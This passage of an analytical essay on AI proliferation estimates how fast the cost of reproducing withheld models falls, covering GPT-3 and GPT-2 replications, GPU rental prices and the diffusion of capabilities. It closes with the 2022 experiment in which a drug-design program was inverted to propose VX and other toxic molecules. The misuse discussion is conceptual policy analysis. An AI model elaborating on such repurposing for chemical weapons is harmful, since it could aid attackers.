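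GPT-2 had been unavailable to the public for only six months. Cottier attributes GPT-3's longer delay to its training compute, which was about a hundred times greater, and to OpenAI's decision not to publish any smaller versions. He also suggests that hardware and compute explain why Stable Diffusion, a public rival to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, arrived much faster than a public rival to GPT-3. Stable Diffusion needed about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and ran on chips that were up to six times more efficient, so it cost perhaps 36 times less to train. He had not checked whether image models are also easier to build in other ways. Still, the order is what one would expect if compute determines the delay.

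### What GPT-3 cost the first time and the second

Rethink Priorities gives the following estimates of what OpenAI and Meta each spent, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trial runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
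| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The figures for GPT-3 are much higher than those from Cottier's formula because the formula is based on the cost of computing on NVIDIA's A100, the chip Meta used, while OpenAI had only the older V100. The two chips cost about the same to rent, but the A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second and the V100 only 125 trillion. Cottier also cites reports that Meta achieved 47% of its chips' top speed and OpenAI 21%. Multiplying the two advantages gives a factor of 5.6, which accounts for most of the sevenfold difference between the final runs. He warns that developers may measure utilisation differently, some over a whole run and others at its peak.

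So Meta saved most of the money by starting later. It also had better public software and OpenAI's paper to work from. A developer that withholds an expensive model can expect the cost of reproducing it to fall even if no one else makes a research discovery, because chip makers keep improving the chips they sell to everyone.

Compute was the largest expense in either case. Cottier estimates that it made up 87% (64–98%) of combined spending on compute and salaries in projects of this kind. Salaries came to about $1.7 million per project, but they are an imperfect measure of the value of skill because they exclude the cost of finding the few engineers who had trained such models before. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3's dataset would have cost around $660,000 ($270,000 to $1.3 million), including labor. For text scraped from the web, this estimate supports Shevlane's view that data is a minor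 obstacle.

### A cheaper recipe

DeepMind's rules for balancing a model's size against its training text appeared two months before Meta's announcement. Researchers often call them the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model DeepMind trained to test them. The law predicts a model's loss L, which measures how badly it guesses the next token:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer can use the same amount of compute to train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more.

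GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (D). The second term is then about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, which brings the total loss to about 2.00. Limited training text therefore added about four times as much to the loss as limited model size, and OpenAI would have done better to train a smaller model on more text.

Cottier calculated that the combination reaching the same loss with the least compute is about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens. The second term of the loss formula rises to 0.14 and the third falls to 0.17, so the sum is again 2.00. The compute drops from 3.15 × 10²³ to 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the original. He estimated that such a run would cost $290,000 ($120,000 to $780,000) for a developer with direct access to the hardware, and $960,000 ($380,000 to $2.6 million) for one renting it at the list price.

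EleutherAI had just used 9.3 × 10²² FLOP to train GPT-NeoX-20B, almost nine tenths of what this recipe requires. If the group had known the scaling law a year earlier, the compute CoreWeave donated would have been nearly enough to train a model as good as GPT-3. That model would have needed about four times as much text as OpenAI used, so data would have become a larger problem, though Cottier still thought it a much smaller one than compute and engineering. By December 2022, he believed EleutherAI could train such a model.

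One weakness of the calculation is that two models with equal loss can differ on particular tasks, because loss averages over all kinds of text. Cottier was somewhat reassured by AlexaTM 20B, a model with roughly these proportions that beat GPT-3 on some tests.

He also used the lower price to forecast how many others would follow. About ten developers had built GPT-3-like models by August 2022. He reasoned that because wealth is very unequally distributed, a threefold fall in price might bring in ten times as many organisations, or about 100 newcomers by August 2024. He then cut the figure to 20 because few would have the skills. Both steps rest on rough judgement, and the final number depends mostly on the second. The count matters less for protecting the public than whether any developer publishes its model instead of selling access, because one published model spares everyone else the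 need for training compute and curated data.

### Was compute the barrier?

Rethink Priorities names access to compute as the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, with engineering skill second. The list of builders supports this. Cottier is 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind in the two years after the GPT-3 paper came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, working either alone or with a university or state body. That would mean no university, volunteer group or very small firm built one alone.

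PanGu-α is an example of a large model trained with too little compute. Huawei built it in 2021 with Peking University, the company Recurrent AI and the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory. It had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens. Cottier is 90% confident that it was clearly less capable than GPT-3, but he cannot tell whether the team cut training short because it lacked money or time, or because it met a fault it could not fix.

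EleutherAI is the best test, because it had the motive, the code and the data. Black told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. After reading Cottier's doubts, Black put the chance that the group had the necessary skill at 40–50%. Cottier thought this too high but still put the chance above 20%, noting that a full-size attempt would have brought problems the team never had to face. Even by Black's estimate, then, the group may have lacked skill as well as compute. Black's colleague Stella Biderman confirmed that the compute shortage had shaped the work, saying that the team could not use as much compute for testing as for training and so settled for its best guess.

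Money explains very little about when the richest companies matched GPT-3. DeepMind finished training Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper appeared. Google did not announce a clearly better model, PaLM, until April 2022, although a former Google engineer told Cottier that laboratories like Google's had the resources before OpenAI did and may not have made it a priority. These companies did not believe that simply enlarging a language model would be worthwhile until they saw GPT-3. Cottier guesses that its appearance sped up the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to eighteen.

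OpenAI had tried to avoid drawing attention to GPT-3. It wrote a deliberately dull paper and published it without the usual blog post. A senior employee said in an interview that the company had also delayed the paper, though only by months, which "doesn't really count". The public hardly noticed for six weeks. Then, in mid-July 2020, the first customers began to post examples of GPT-3 writing working software, and Google searches for the model rose from 1–2% of their peak to their peak within about two weeks. Giving customers access through a server kept the weights out of reach, but it also publicised the model and encouraged others to build rivals. Cottier ranks publicity as the largest factor that sped up imitation, ahead of donated compute and free software.

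Withholding the weights therefore hindered volunteer groups, which knew about the result but could not pay for the training. A rich laboratory such as DeepMind could pay, so to slow it OpenAI would have had to hide the finding that the training was worthwhile, and the secret might not have lasted long. Cottier estimates that without the published papers, another developer would have arrived at a comparable model in about six months (again with a range of one to eighteen).

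None of this explains the full two years. Naver announced HyperCLOVA after twelve months, and Cottier thinks it about as likely as not that the model matched GPT-3. AI21 Labs, a start-up that had raised $34.5 million, announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo about three months later. Either company could have ended the protection period by publishing its weights. Cameron, the OpenAI employee who gave the moat "a year, at best", was roughly right about when others would be able to afford such a model. If he meant that a public copy would follow at once, he was wrong, because the companies that could afford one wanted to sell access or feared misuse. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that the company withheld Gopher to limit the spread of things that could cause harm.

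Most of the people eager to release an open replacement for GPT-3 could not afford the compute to train one. That barrier held until an organisation that could pay also wanted to publish. Meta and BigScience both presented their releases as a response to the withholding. Meta complained in its paper that restricted access had kept researchers from studying how large models work and why they fail. BigScience said it wanted to make such models accessible to universities, non-profits and small companies, which could hardly create or even use them. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3 had created demand for an open alternative, and by 2022 two sponsors with several million dollars were ready to meet it.

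### What people could do with the weights

A very large model is hard to use even when the copy is free. Leahy told Shevlane that the hardware to run GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that people complained they could not use even the model with 2.7 billion parameters. When EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, someone on Twitter asked what they were supposed to download it to. Shevlane thinks this difficulty took some pressure off OpenAI, because a paid server was the easiest way to use GPT-3 anyway.

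Renting chips makes the obstacle much smaller. Rethink Priorities calculates that someone with the right training could rent enough chips to run BLOOM for a day for about $240 and produce 150 million words, which would have cost $4,000 from OpenAI. Writing the equivalent of 1% of all tweets for a year would take around $160,000 of compute ($88,000 to $260,000) and ten specialists costing about $250,000.

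Free weights thus cut the cost of a campaign from millions of dollars to about $410,000 for a propagandist who would otherwise have had to train a model first. They also let the propagandist avoid OpenAI's reviewers and its ban on such uses. A state with a serious interest in propaganda could have paid either amount. Two years of withholding kept out people with a few hundred thousand dollars and some technical staff, a considerably more capable group than the one GPT-2's barrier had stopped. Cottier's costings do not address how many of them wanted to run such a campaign.

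### Favours from suppliers and states

Google donated compute to show off its TPUs, CoreWeave wanted to learn what to buy, and the French agencies were paying for research that universities could not otherwise do. Cottier found that donated compute had so far helped universities, volunteers and smaller companies reach the level that the leading laboratories had reached in 2020, but had not helped them catch up with those laboratories. He noted that governments preferred to pay for machines and leave the training to people who already knew how to do it, and that state-sponsored laboratories in China had supported several projects this way.

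The gifts grew quickly, from TPU time worth about $500,000 for the Brown students in 2019 to a French grant worth $3.4 million for BLOOM three years later. But Robin, the OpenAI employee who expected the moat to widen, was thinking of experiments that cost billions. A single billion-dollar run would need a gift almost 300 times as large as the French one. No chip supplier could justify that as marketing, and a government that spent so much would have to defend it as a major public project.

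Cottier also expected that by 2030 the most advanced models would be far too expensive for anyone except large technology companies and states, though he was unsure how fast hardware and software would improve. He thought smaller groups would not be the first to reach a new level of capability, but could reach it later, once the cost of building a model at that level had fallen far enough.

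## GPT-2 retrained for under $100: how fast training costs fall

GPT-2 is the best model for measuring how quickly the cost of matching an old model falls, because people have kept training models as good as it since 2019 and several of them published what they paid.

In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy spent $73 training a model that beat GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests of language models. His model scored 0.2585, and GPT-2 scores 0.2565. He used *nanochat* (2025), his free program for training small language models, on a rented machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Training took 3.04 hours at about $24 an hour. The run was Karpathy's first entry on nanochat's public leaderboard for the shortest time needed to beat GPT-2 on CORE.

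He estimates that the original run cost about 590 times as much. Willison quotes him as calling this a 600-fold fall over seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. That annual rate compounds to about 610-fold over seven years.

The runs in between show that the fall was uneven.

| Run | Hardware | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPUs | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| Karpathy, 2024 | eight H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
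| nanochat, October 2025 | eight H100s | about 12 hours | about $290 |
| First leaderboard entry, 29 January 2026 | eight H100s | 3.04 hours | about $73 |
| Fourth entry, 4 March 2026 | eight H100s | 2.02 hours | about $48 |
| Sixth entry, 2026 | eight H100s | 1.65 hours | about $40 |

The $672 figure comes from Morales's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and the 12 hours from Willison. The fastest entry comes from *Train your own ChatGPT*, a guide by the software vendor Apidog. The costs for October 2025 and the sixth entry assume the same $24 an hour. The March run could have cost about $15 on spot capacity, which the owner can take back at any moment.

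Between 2019 and 2024, the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell 64-fold, or by a factor of 2.3 a year. It then fell another ninefold in less than two years, or by a factor of more than three a year. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because Karpathy's 2024 model matched GPT-2 on a single test, HellaSwag, while his 2026 model beat it on the combined score.

### Chips, methods and data

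Hans Gundlach, who studies the efficiency of AI training, splits the first of these falls into three factors in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026). A dollar rented about ten times as much computing power on an H100 in 2024 as on Google's TPU in 2019. Karpathy's 2024 run also used about a third as many operations as OpenAI's. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of roughly 2.25 to software that made better use of the chips. He warns that the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four because OpenAI never reported exactly how much text it used, so the software gain might be much larger or might not exist.

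The rent for a machine fell only from $28 to $24 an hour between 2024 and January 2026, so most of the savings came from cutting training time from 24 hours to three. The chips stayed the same, so better methods and data must account for the shorter time. The 6 × N × D rule gives about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations for Karpathy's 2024 run, which had 1.5 billion parameters (N) and about 30 billion training tokens (D). The leaderboard's documentation on Mintlify gives 4.3 × 10¹⁹ for his January entry, about a sixth as many, so most of the time saved came from doing fewer operations.

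He saved some of it by using better text. On 4 March he and another contributor switched to ClimbMix, a dataset from NVIDIA, and training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The leaderboard lists no other change for that entry, so the better dataset cut chip time by about a quarter. A developer that keeps curated data private can create a barrier for others, but releasing the data reduces the compute they need.

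Gundlach thinks people overestimate how much better text has improved training efficiency. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same web pages about ten times, while later runs mostly used each text only once. OpenAI could have done the same by collecting more pages. Gundlach suspects that better text alone made training two to four times as efficient.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest, comes closer to isolating the effect of better training methods. Entrants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on a fixed dataset and eight H100s until it predicts text to a set accuracy. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the 77 records that 36 people set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup on the same chips and data.

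Only a small part of that gain came from ideas invented during the contest. METR credits them with a factor of 1.6, compared with 3.0 for ideas that entrants adapted and 6.7 for ideas they took directly from papers or software libraries. One record gained 30% just by moving to a newly released part of PyTorch. Many of the ideas had been around for years, so Gundlach spreads the gain over the whole period since 2019, which gives an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. With better use of data included, his estimate rises to 2.2 times a year.

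### Who paid for the recipe

When Karpathy announced the 2024 run, StartledWatermelon, a participant in an online discussion, objected that the $672 figure left out the cost of Karpathy's time. He thought the staff who developed GPT-2 had cost at least ten times as much as the chips. Karpathy had also reproduced the model without repeating the many experiments behind it. In 2019, people might not even have known how fast to adjust the weights of such a model. furrypony2718, who had started the discussion, replied that the figure was meant to show what a technology eventually costs once everyone has learned how to do it, not what it costs to invent.

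The eventual cost matters more to a developer deciding whether to withhold weights, because an imitator starts from whatever the inventors and earlier imitators have published. But the imitator has that advantage only if they publish. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and training methods but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023, so a rival trying to match GPT-4 had to repeat some of the research that Karpathy could skip.

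The research that makes training cheaper is expensive. In July METR (2026) interviewed two of the speedrun's most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% gain takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, more than 30 times the price of Karpathy's $73 run. At the same rate, the contest's 31-fold gain would have cost over $800,000 in labour, although the early records, which mostly reused known ideas, were probably cheaper. METR considers its estimate very uncertain. Volunteers did most of this work and gave away the code, so newcomers can use the results for free.

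AI agents have begun to do some of the searching for faster training methods. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) reports that in two days agents found about 20 improvements and cut the training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The agents tested ideas on small models that trained in five minutes, and the successful ideas were applied to the full-size model. Further changes from the same system produced the 1.65-hour record.

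In other trials the gains cost far more. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two coding agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks on the company's idle chips. They used about 14,000 hours on H200s, a newer NVIDIA chip, and cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. METR's trials suggest that agents do well on small budgets and then run out of ideas. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, but people were better value once the budget exceeded a few thousand dollars. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. These trials tested agents working alone, and an expert using one as an assistant might get further.

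### Do larger models follow the same curve?

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. One machine can train it, whereas a large model needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data and sometimes break down. Another participant in the discussion of Karpathy's 2024 run pointed out that beyond a certain size, the connections between machines limit training speed more than the chips do. The cost of dealing with these problems may fall at a different rate from the cost of computation.

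Estimates of algorithmic efficiency for language models in general are higher than Gundlach's figure of 1.6 for the small one. They leave out cheaper chips and count only how much less compute a given performance requires. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three:

- The research institute Epoch AI found that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, which is 2.8 times a year. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models from 2012 to 2023.
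- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about four times a year in 2025.
- Gundlach and colleagues estimated about three times a year, also in 2025.

Gundlach and colleagues derived their figure of three differently, from the falling prices of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Those prices can fall even when training costs do not. A developer can even spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A falling price per answer is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to rebuild the model.

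In a second study, Gundlach and colleagues tested particular improvements experimentally to see why large models gain more than small ones. They found that a few improvements, including the transformer and DeepMind's Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text, save proportionally more compute as the training run grows. Most others help about equally at every size. For models trained with around 10¹⁸ operations, Gundlach puts the gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 155-fold, or 1.6 times a year, the same rate as in the speedrun.

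Today's largest models will not necessarily become cheap to copy faster than GPT-2 did. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule produced much of the past gain in training efficiency at large scale, and a developer can adopt each of them only once. Someone copying a model that already uses both needs new improvements of the same kind, and nobody knows how often those will come.

Techniques from small contests sometimes work on larger models. The speedrun's third record introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting the weights. The developers of two much larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, expects some of the other tricks to work only on small models.

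### From $100 million to $1 million

If the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

t = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(r)

If a run that costs $100 million today falls to $1 million, C₀ / C₁ is 100. At GPT-2's rate, a 2.5-fold fall each year, that takes ln(100) / ln(2.5) = 4.61 / 0.92, or about five years. The table also shows how long the cost takes to fall to $3.4 million, the value of the French grant for BLOOM.

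| Annual fall | Years to $3.4 million | Years to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 3 times | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The second row's rate is close to published estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency, if chips get no cheaper. The third is close to Amodei's guess of 4x a year combined with cheaper computing. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, as it did for machine-learning chips up to 2021, it grows about 1.4x a year, and 4 × 1.4 is 5.6. The rate matters more than the starting price. Halving the initial cost to $50 million would shorten the first row's five years by only nine months, whereas going from the lowest rate to the highest nearly halves the wait.

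All these time estimates assume that the imitator knows the current methods and can find suitable data. They also assume the rate stays constant for years, which the GPT-2 series gives little reason to expect.

### When chips get dearer

Renting chips has recently become more expensive. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month about the prices they agree on. According to the firm's *The Great GPU Shortage*, a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38%. Demand for running models, especially for coding agents, had surged. Memory chips had also become so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres.

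The price history accompanying SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts contracts of this kind at $2.10 to $2.70 in April. After that, a market price became hard to identify. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* reports that by mid-2026 only a few suppliers still offered one-year terms, and that some wanted full payment in advance.

In mid-October, the price of renting an H100 was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). By early November, the median listed price was $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 reserved in advance, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which excludes privately negotiated contracts.

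Contract prices are lower because customers commit for months or years and often pay part upfront. They also change sooner than list prices, which suppliers tend to leave alone for long periods, letting the chips sell out before raising the price in one step. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Both kinds of price have risen in 2026. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz put the increase since January at 35% for H100s and 160% for H200s, figures that Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* repeated in October.

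Amateurs who need a machine for an afternoon pay the list price, while companies that train for months negotiate a contract. At November's price of $3.92 per GPU-hour, Karpathy's January run would cost $95 instead of $73. The 1.65-hour record would cost $52, still less than the January run did at the time, because better methods saved more than the higher rental price added.

The rise in rent matters more for larger runs. If training costs fall by a factor of 2.5 each year, a 38% increase in rent cancels about four months of progress, and this increase took five months. A team that needs hundreds of chips may also find none to rent at any price. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis asked suppliers for just 64 H100s or H200s, and half had sold out. EleutherAI had the same difficulty in 2021. Higher rents and chip shortages can therefore lengthen a protection period, even though they have nothing to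 do with the withheld model.

### Old capabilities for the poor, new ones for the rich

Cheaper training helps rich developers as well as poor ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the result with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars in compute, and the price of hardware determines how many operations b that buys. Algorithmic efficiency then determines the performance p of the trained model:

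b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, with two effects. A given performance requires a smaller investment, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given investment buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. For example, training an image-recognition program to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Someone who still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could go well beyond the old standard.

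Suppose a dangerous capability appears only above a certain level of performance. At first nobody can reach that level. As training becomes more efficient, the developer with the largest budget reaches it first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then, the first developer has a better model.

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had already described both effects for data. If performance is a function f(d) of the amount of data d, a method that makes each example count a times as much, with a greater than 1, changes it to f(a × d). People with little data can then do what once required a lot, and people with a lot can do better than before. The paper mentions faked video as a case where this matters for misuse. A method that needed thousands of hours of footage of the victim would do much less harm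 than one the paper cites that could work from 32 frames. Better methods can therefore weaken the protection that comes from scarce data, as well as the protection that comes from expensive compute.

The basic model keeps every budget constant, but the largest budgets have grown quickly. Pilz and colleagues quote $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 (a lower estimate than Cottier's) and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. That is a 22-fold increase in three years, or 2.8 times a year. Over a longer period, they estimate that the leaders' spending on training doubled only every two years, so the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 may have been unusually large.

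If training costs fall 2.5 times a year, the earlier formula implies that a team always limited to $1 million has to wait 1.7 years to match a $4.6 million run, five years to match a $100 million run, and seven and a half years to match a $1 billion run. The wait grows with the cost of the run, which supports the case for concentrating restraint on the most expensive models. It also fits the widening moat that Robin at OpenAI expected.

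But the gap widens only between the leader and its competitors at the same point in time. Each year brings others closer to being able to reproduce any particular model, however much the leader spends on its successors. If a model that costs $100 million to train today would let a criminal do serious harm, then in five years a criminal group with $1 million could train one just as harmful, even if the leader has something far more powerful by then.

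A lead helps if the leader can use it for defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a security tool that finds weaknesses in software before attackers with weaker models do. In other fields the attacker has the advantage. Pilz and colleagues doubt, for example, that a very capable protein-prediction model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. In such fields a lead is useful mainly as time to prepare, so they want leading developers to test for dangerous capabilities early and share what they find with governments.

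Their model also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. After Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, people could run a model of that quality without waiting for training costs to fall.

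## The toxic molecule generator of 2022: a hazardous result that needed little compute

It took seven years before one person could train GPT-2 for $73, but some results are about that cheap from the start. For a conference in 2021, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, used an old computer to generate 40,000 molecules in less than six hours that its software predicted to be extremely poisonous.

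The conference takes place every two years and covers scientific advances that could affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against such weapons, helps run it. The organisers had asked the company to explain how someone could misuse AI built for drug discovery, so Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, tried it. They described the experiment in a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, with Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

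The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them with models that predict their effects on the body. Normally, predicted activity against a disease raises a molecule's score and predicted toxicity lowers it. The team made predicted toxicity raise the score instead, as Ekins shows in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, slides that reproduce the start of the commentary. The output included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the models rated as even more toxic. Nobody had entered the exact structure of VX, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

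The team used a 2015 Mac and training data from a public database, and its software, MegaSyn, resembles programs that anyone can download. In an interview with The Verge, which the journalist Mathew Ingram reposted, Urbina said that somebody who could program and knew some machine learning could probably build something similar in "a good weekend of work". Von Csefalvay (2022), a critic of the commentary, estimated in *A different shade of grey* that repurposing such software would take a few hours and about $100 of cloud computing.

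Ekins and his coauthors left the details of their method out of the commentary, though the journal's reviewers could see them. Spiez Laboratory had checked the text before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut more from it. All this took five months. Ekins recalls that the journal then accidentally released the commentary before telling the authors.

Ekins and Urbina worried that merely running the program had crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow down the list of molecules or test any of them. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that this was the right decision because they had already shown what they needed to show.

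### What withholding can do when rebuilding is cheap

If withholding a model protects the public in proportion to the cost of rebuilding it, withholding this generator should provide almost no protection. In the earlier formula, an imitator's wait depends on the ratio of that cost to the imitator's budget. If both are $100, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the imitator does not have to wait.

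Withholding the code delays an imitator by about a weekend, the time it takes to write a new version. Withholding the weights delays them no longer than that, because they can train new ones on the same kind of machine. The training data was public before the experiment began. People who wanted GPT-3 without paying for the training had to wait for Meta or BigScience to publish a copy, but an imitator of the molecule generator can train one without waiting for a release. Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute would not cover such a project.

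That leaves silence about the finding, or control over some later step that a poisoner still has to take.

Keeping a dangerous idea secret helps only while other people have not thought of it. Von Csefalvay thought that almost everyone in computational drug design already knew that a program able to avoid toxicity could be made to seek it. Yet Ekins and his co-authors wrote that this had never occurred to them in decades of work in the field. Both accounts are believable, because the idea is obvious to anyone who asks the question, and the company had not asked it until the conference organisers did. Secrecy might therefore have kept the idea from some people who were not looking for it, but it would hardly have hindered a state weapons programme, whose staff look for such ideas as part of their job. Secrecy also cannot be restored after publication. Ekins and his co-authors wrote that they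 could erase their molecules, but "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them".

Another option is to tamper with the data before publishing it. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, looked for a way to share chemical measurements without helping anyone to predict dangerous molecules. The obvious method is to leave the dangerous ones out, as the developers of the biological model Evo 2 did with viruses that infect humans. Campbell and colleagues found that this fails for chemical data of this kind, because a model can learn the trend from the remaining molecules and extend it to the missing ones. They proposed adding random errors to the sensitive part of the data instead, with the aim that

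E[(f̂(x) − y)² | sensitive] ≫ E[(f̂(x) − y)² | not sensitive]

In this formula, x describes a molecule, y is its measured property, f̂(x) is the model's prediction, and E is an average. A model trained on the altered data should make far larger errors on sensitive molecules than on the rest. The researchers tested this on artificial data and on measurements of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, which they used as a harmless substitute for toxicity. Predictions for the sensitive part of the data became more erratic, and some kinds of noise also pulled them towards the average.

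Adding errors to toxicity data could hurt the people the data is meant to serve, because chemists need accurate data to avoid making harmful drugs by accident. The method also can't alter copies of a public database that others have already downloaded. Campbell and colleagues expect that a state could reproduce the original data anyway, and they hope only to stop individuals and small groups.

### From a predicted molecule to a real one

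Nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), called them "highly toxic", but this was only the models' prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes more narrowly that the experiment proved such software is easy to redirect but provided no evidence that the new molecules are as poisonous as predicted. There is good reason to doubt the predictions because, as Von Csefalvay points out, a molecule's structure reveals only part of what it will do, and many promising drug candidates turn out not to work or cost too much to produce.

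A second objection is that design was never the main obstacle. Campbell and colleagues describe a chain of steps between the wish to do harm and the harm itself, including designing a substance, obtaining materials, making the substance in quantity, testing it and releasing it. Each step needs some mix of skill and resources, so making design easier helps an attacker only if design was the obstacle.

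Finding a new agent was probably not the barrier to chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, used an agent that was already well known. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) called the experiment a wake-up call but judged that an attacker would still find a known agent easier than a new one. They almost certainly understood the result, since they work on arms control at Spiez Laboratory and Invernizzi was one of them.

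Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that such programmes had repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. She considered regulation premature until someone showed that the software would help develop a weapon. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins University, replied in effect that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work of someone who had the other necessary skills.

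The sceptics are persuasive about the size of the danger, but their argument does not support withholding the code. If the hard part is making the substance, an attacker who has the code is hardly any closer to a weapon, and society should control production. Urbina and his co-authors had reached a similar view from the opposite position, complaining that companies which make chemicals to order faced "few if any checks" against producing new toxic agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether a chemist or a program designed it, so its effect depends on how well suppliers and governments enforce it. Unlike a compute barrier, controls on production do not weaken when chips get cheaper or another copy of the software appears.

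### Whether publication helped the defenders

Publication could still be justified if the people responsible for such controls learned more from it than attackers did. Officials did pay attention. Ekins lists a White House meeting in March 2022, a talk in June to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, and an invitation to a workshop of the international chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. The FBI also called. Yet in his slides Ekins also asks whether the result should have been published at all, and he advises researchers to weigh the benefits and risks before starting such work.

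The proposals from Urbina and his colleagues would have had less effect than the publicity. They suggested that developers offer such software only through a server, with a waiting list like the one for GPT-3, and that researchers have a hotline to report anyone who designs toxic molecules without a medical purpose. A server would let Collaborations Pharmaceuticals watch what its own customers do with MegaSyn, but, as Urbina's weekend estimate implies, it could not stop anyone who used one of the free programs instead. Von Csefalvay made this objection and feared a worse outcome, in which alarming headlines would lead to rules that burdened legitimate research without hindering a determined attacker.

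The commentary probably helped defenders more than attackers. An expert could have worked out the idea unaided, whereas many officials had no reason to think of it. Newspapers also told amateurs about it, but they are the least likely to get through the later steps.

### Faces: fake videos and a classifier

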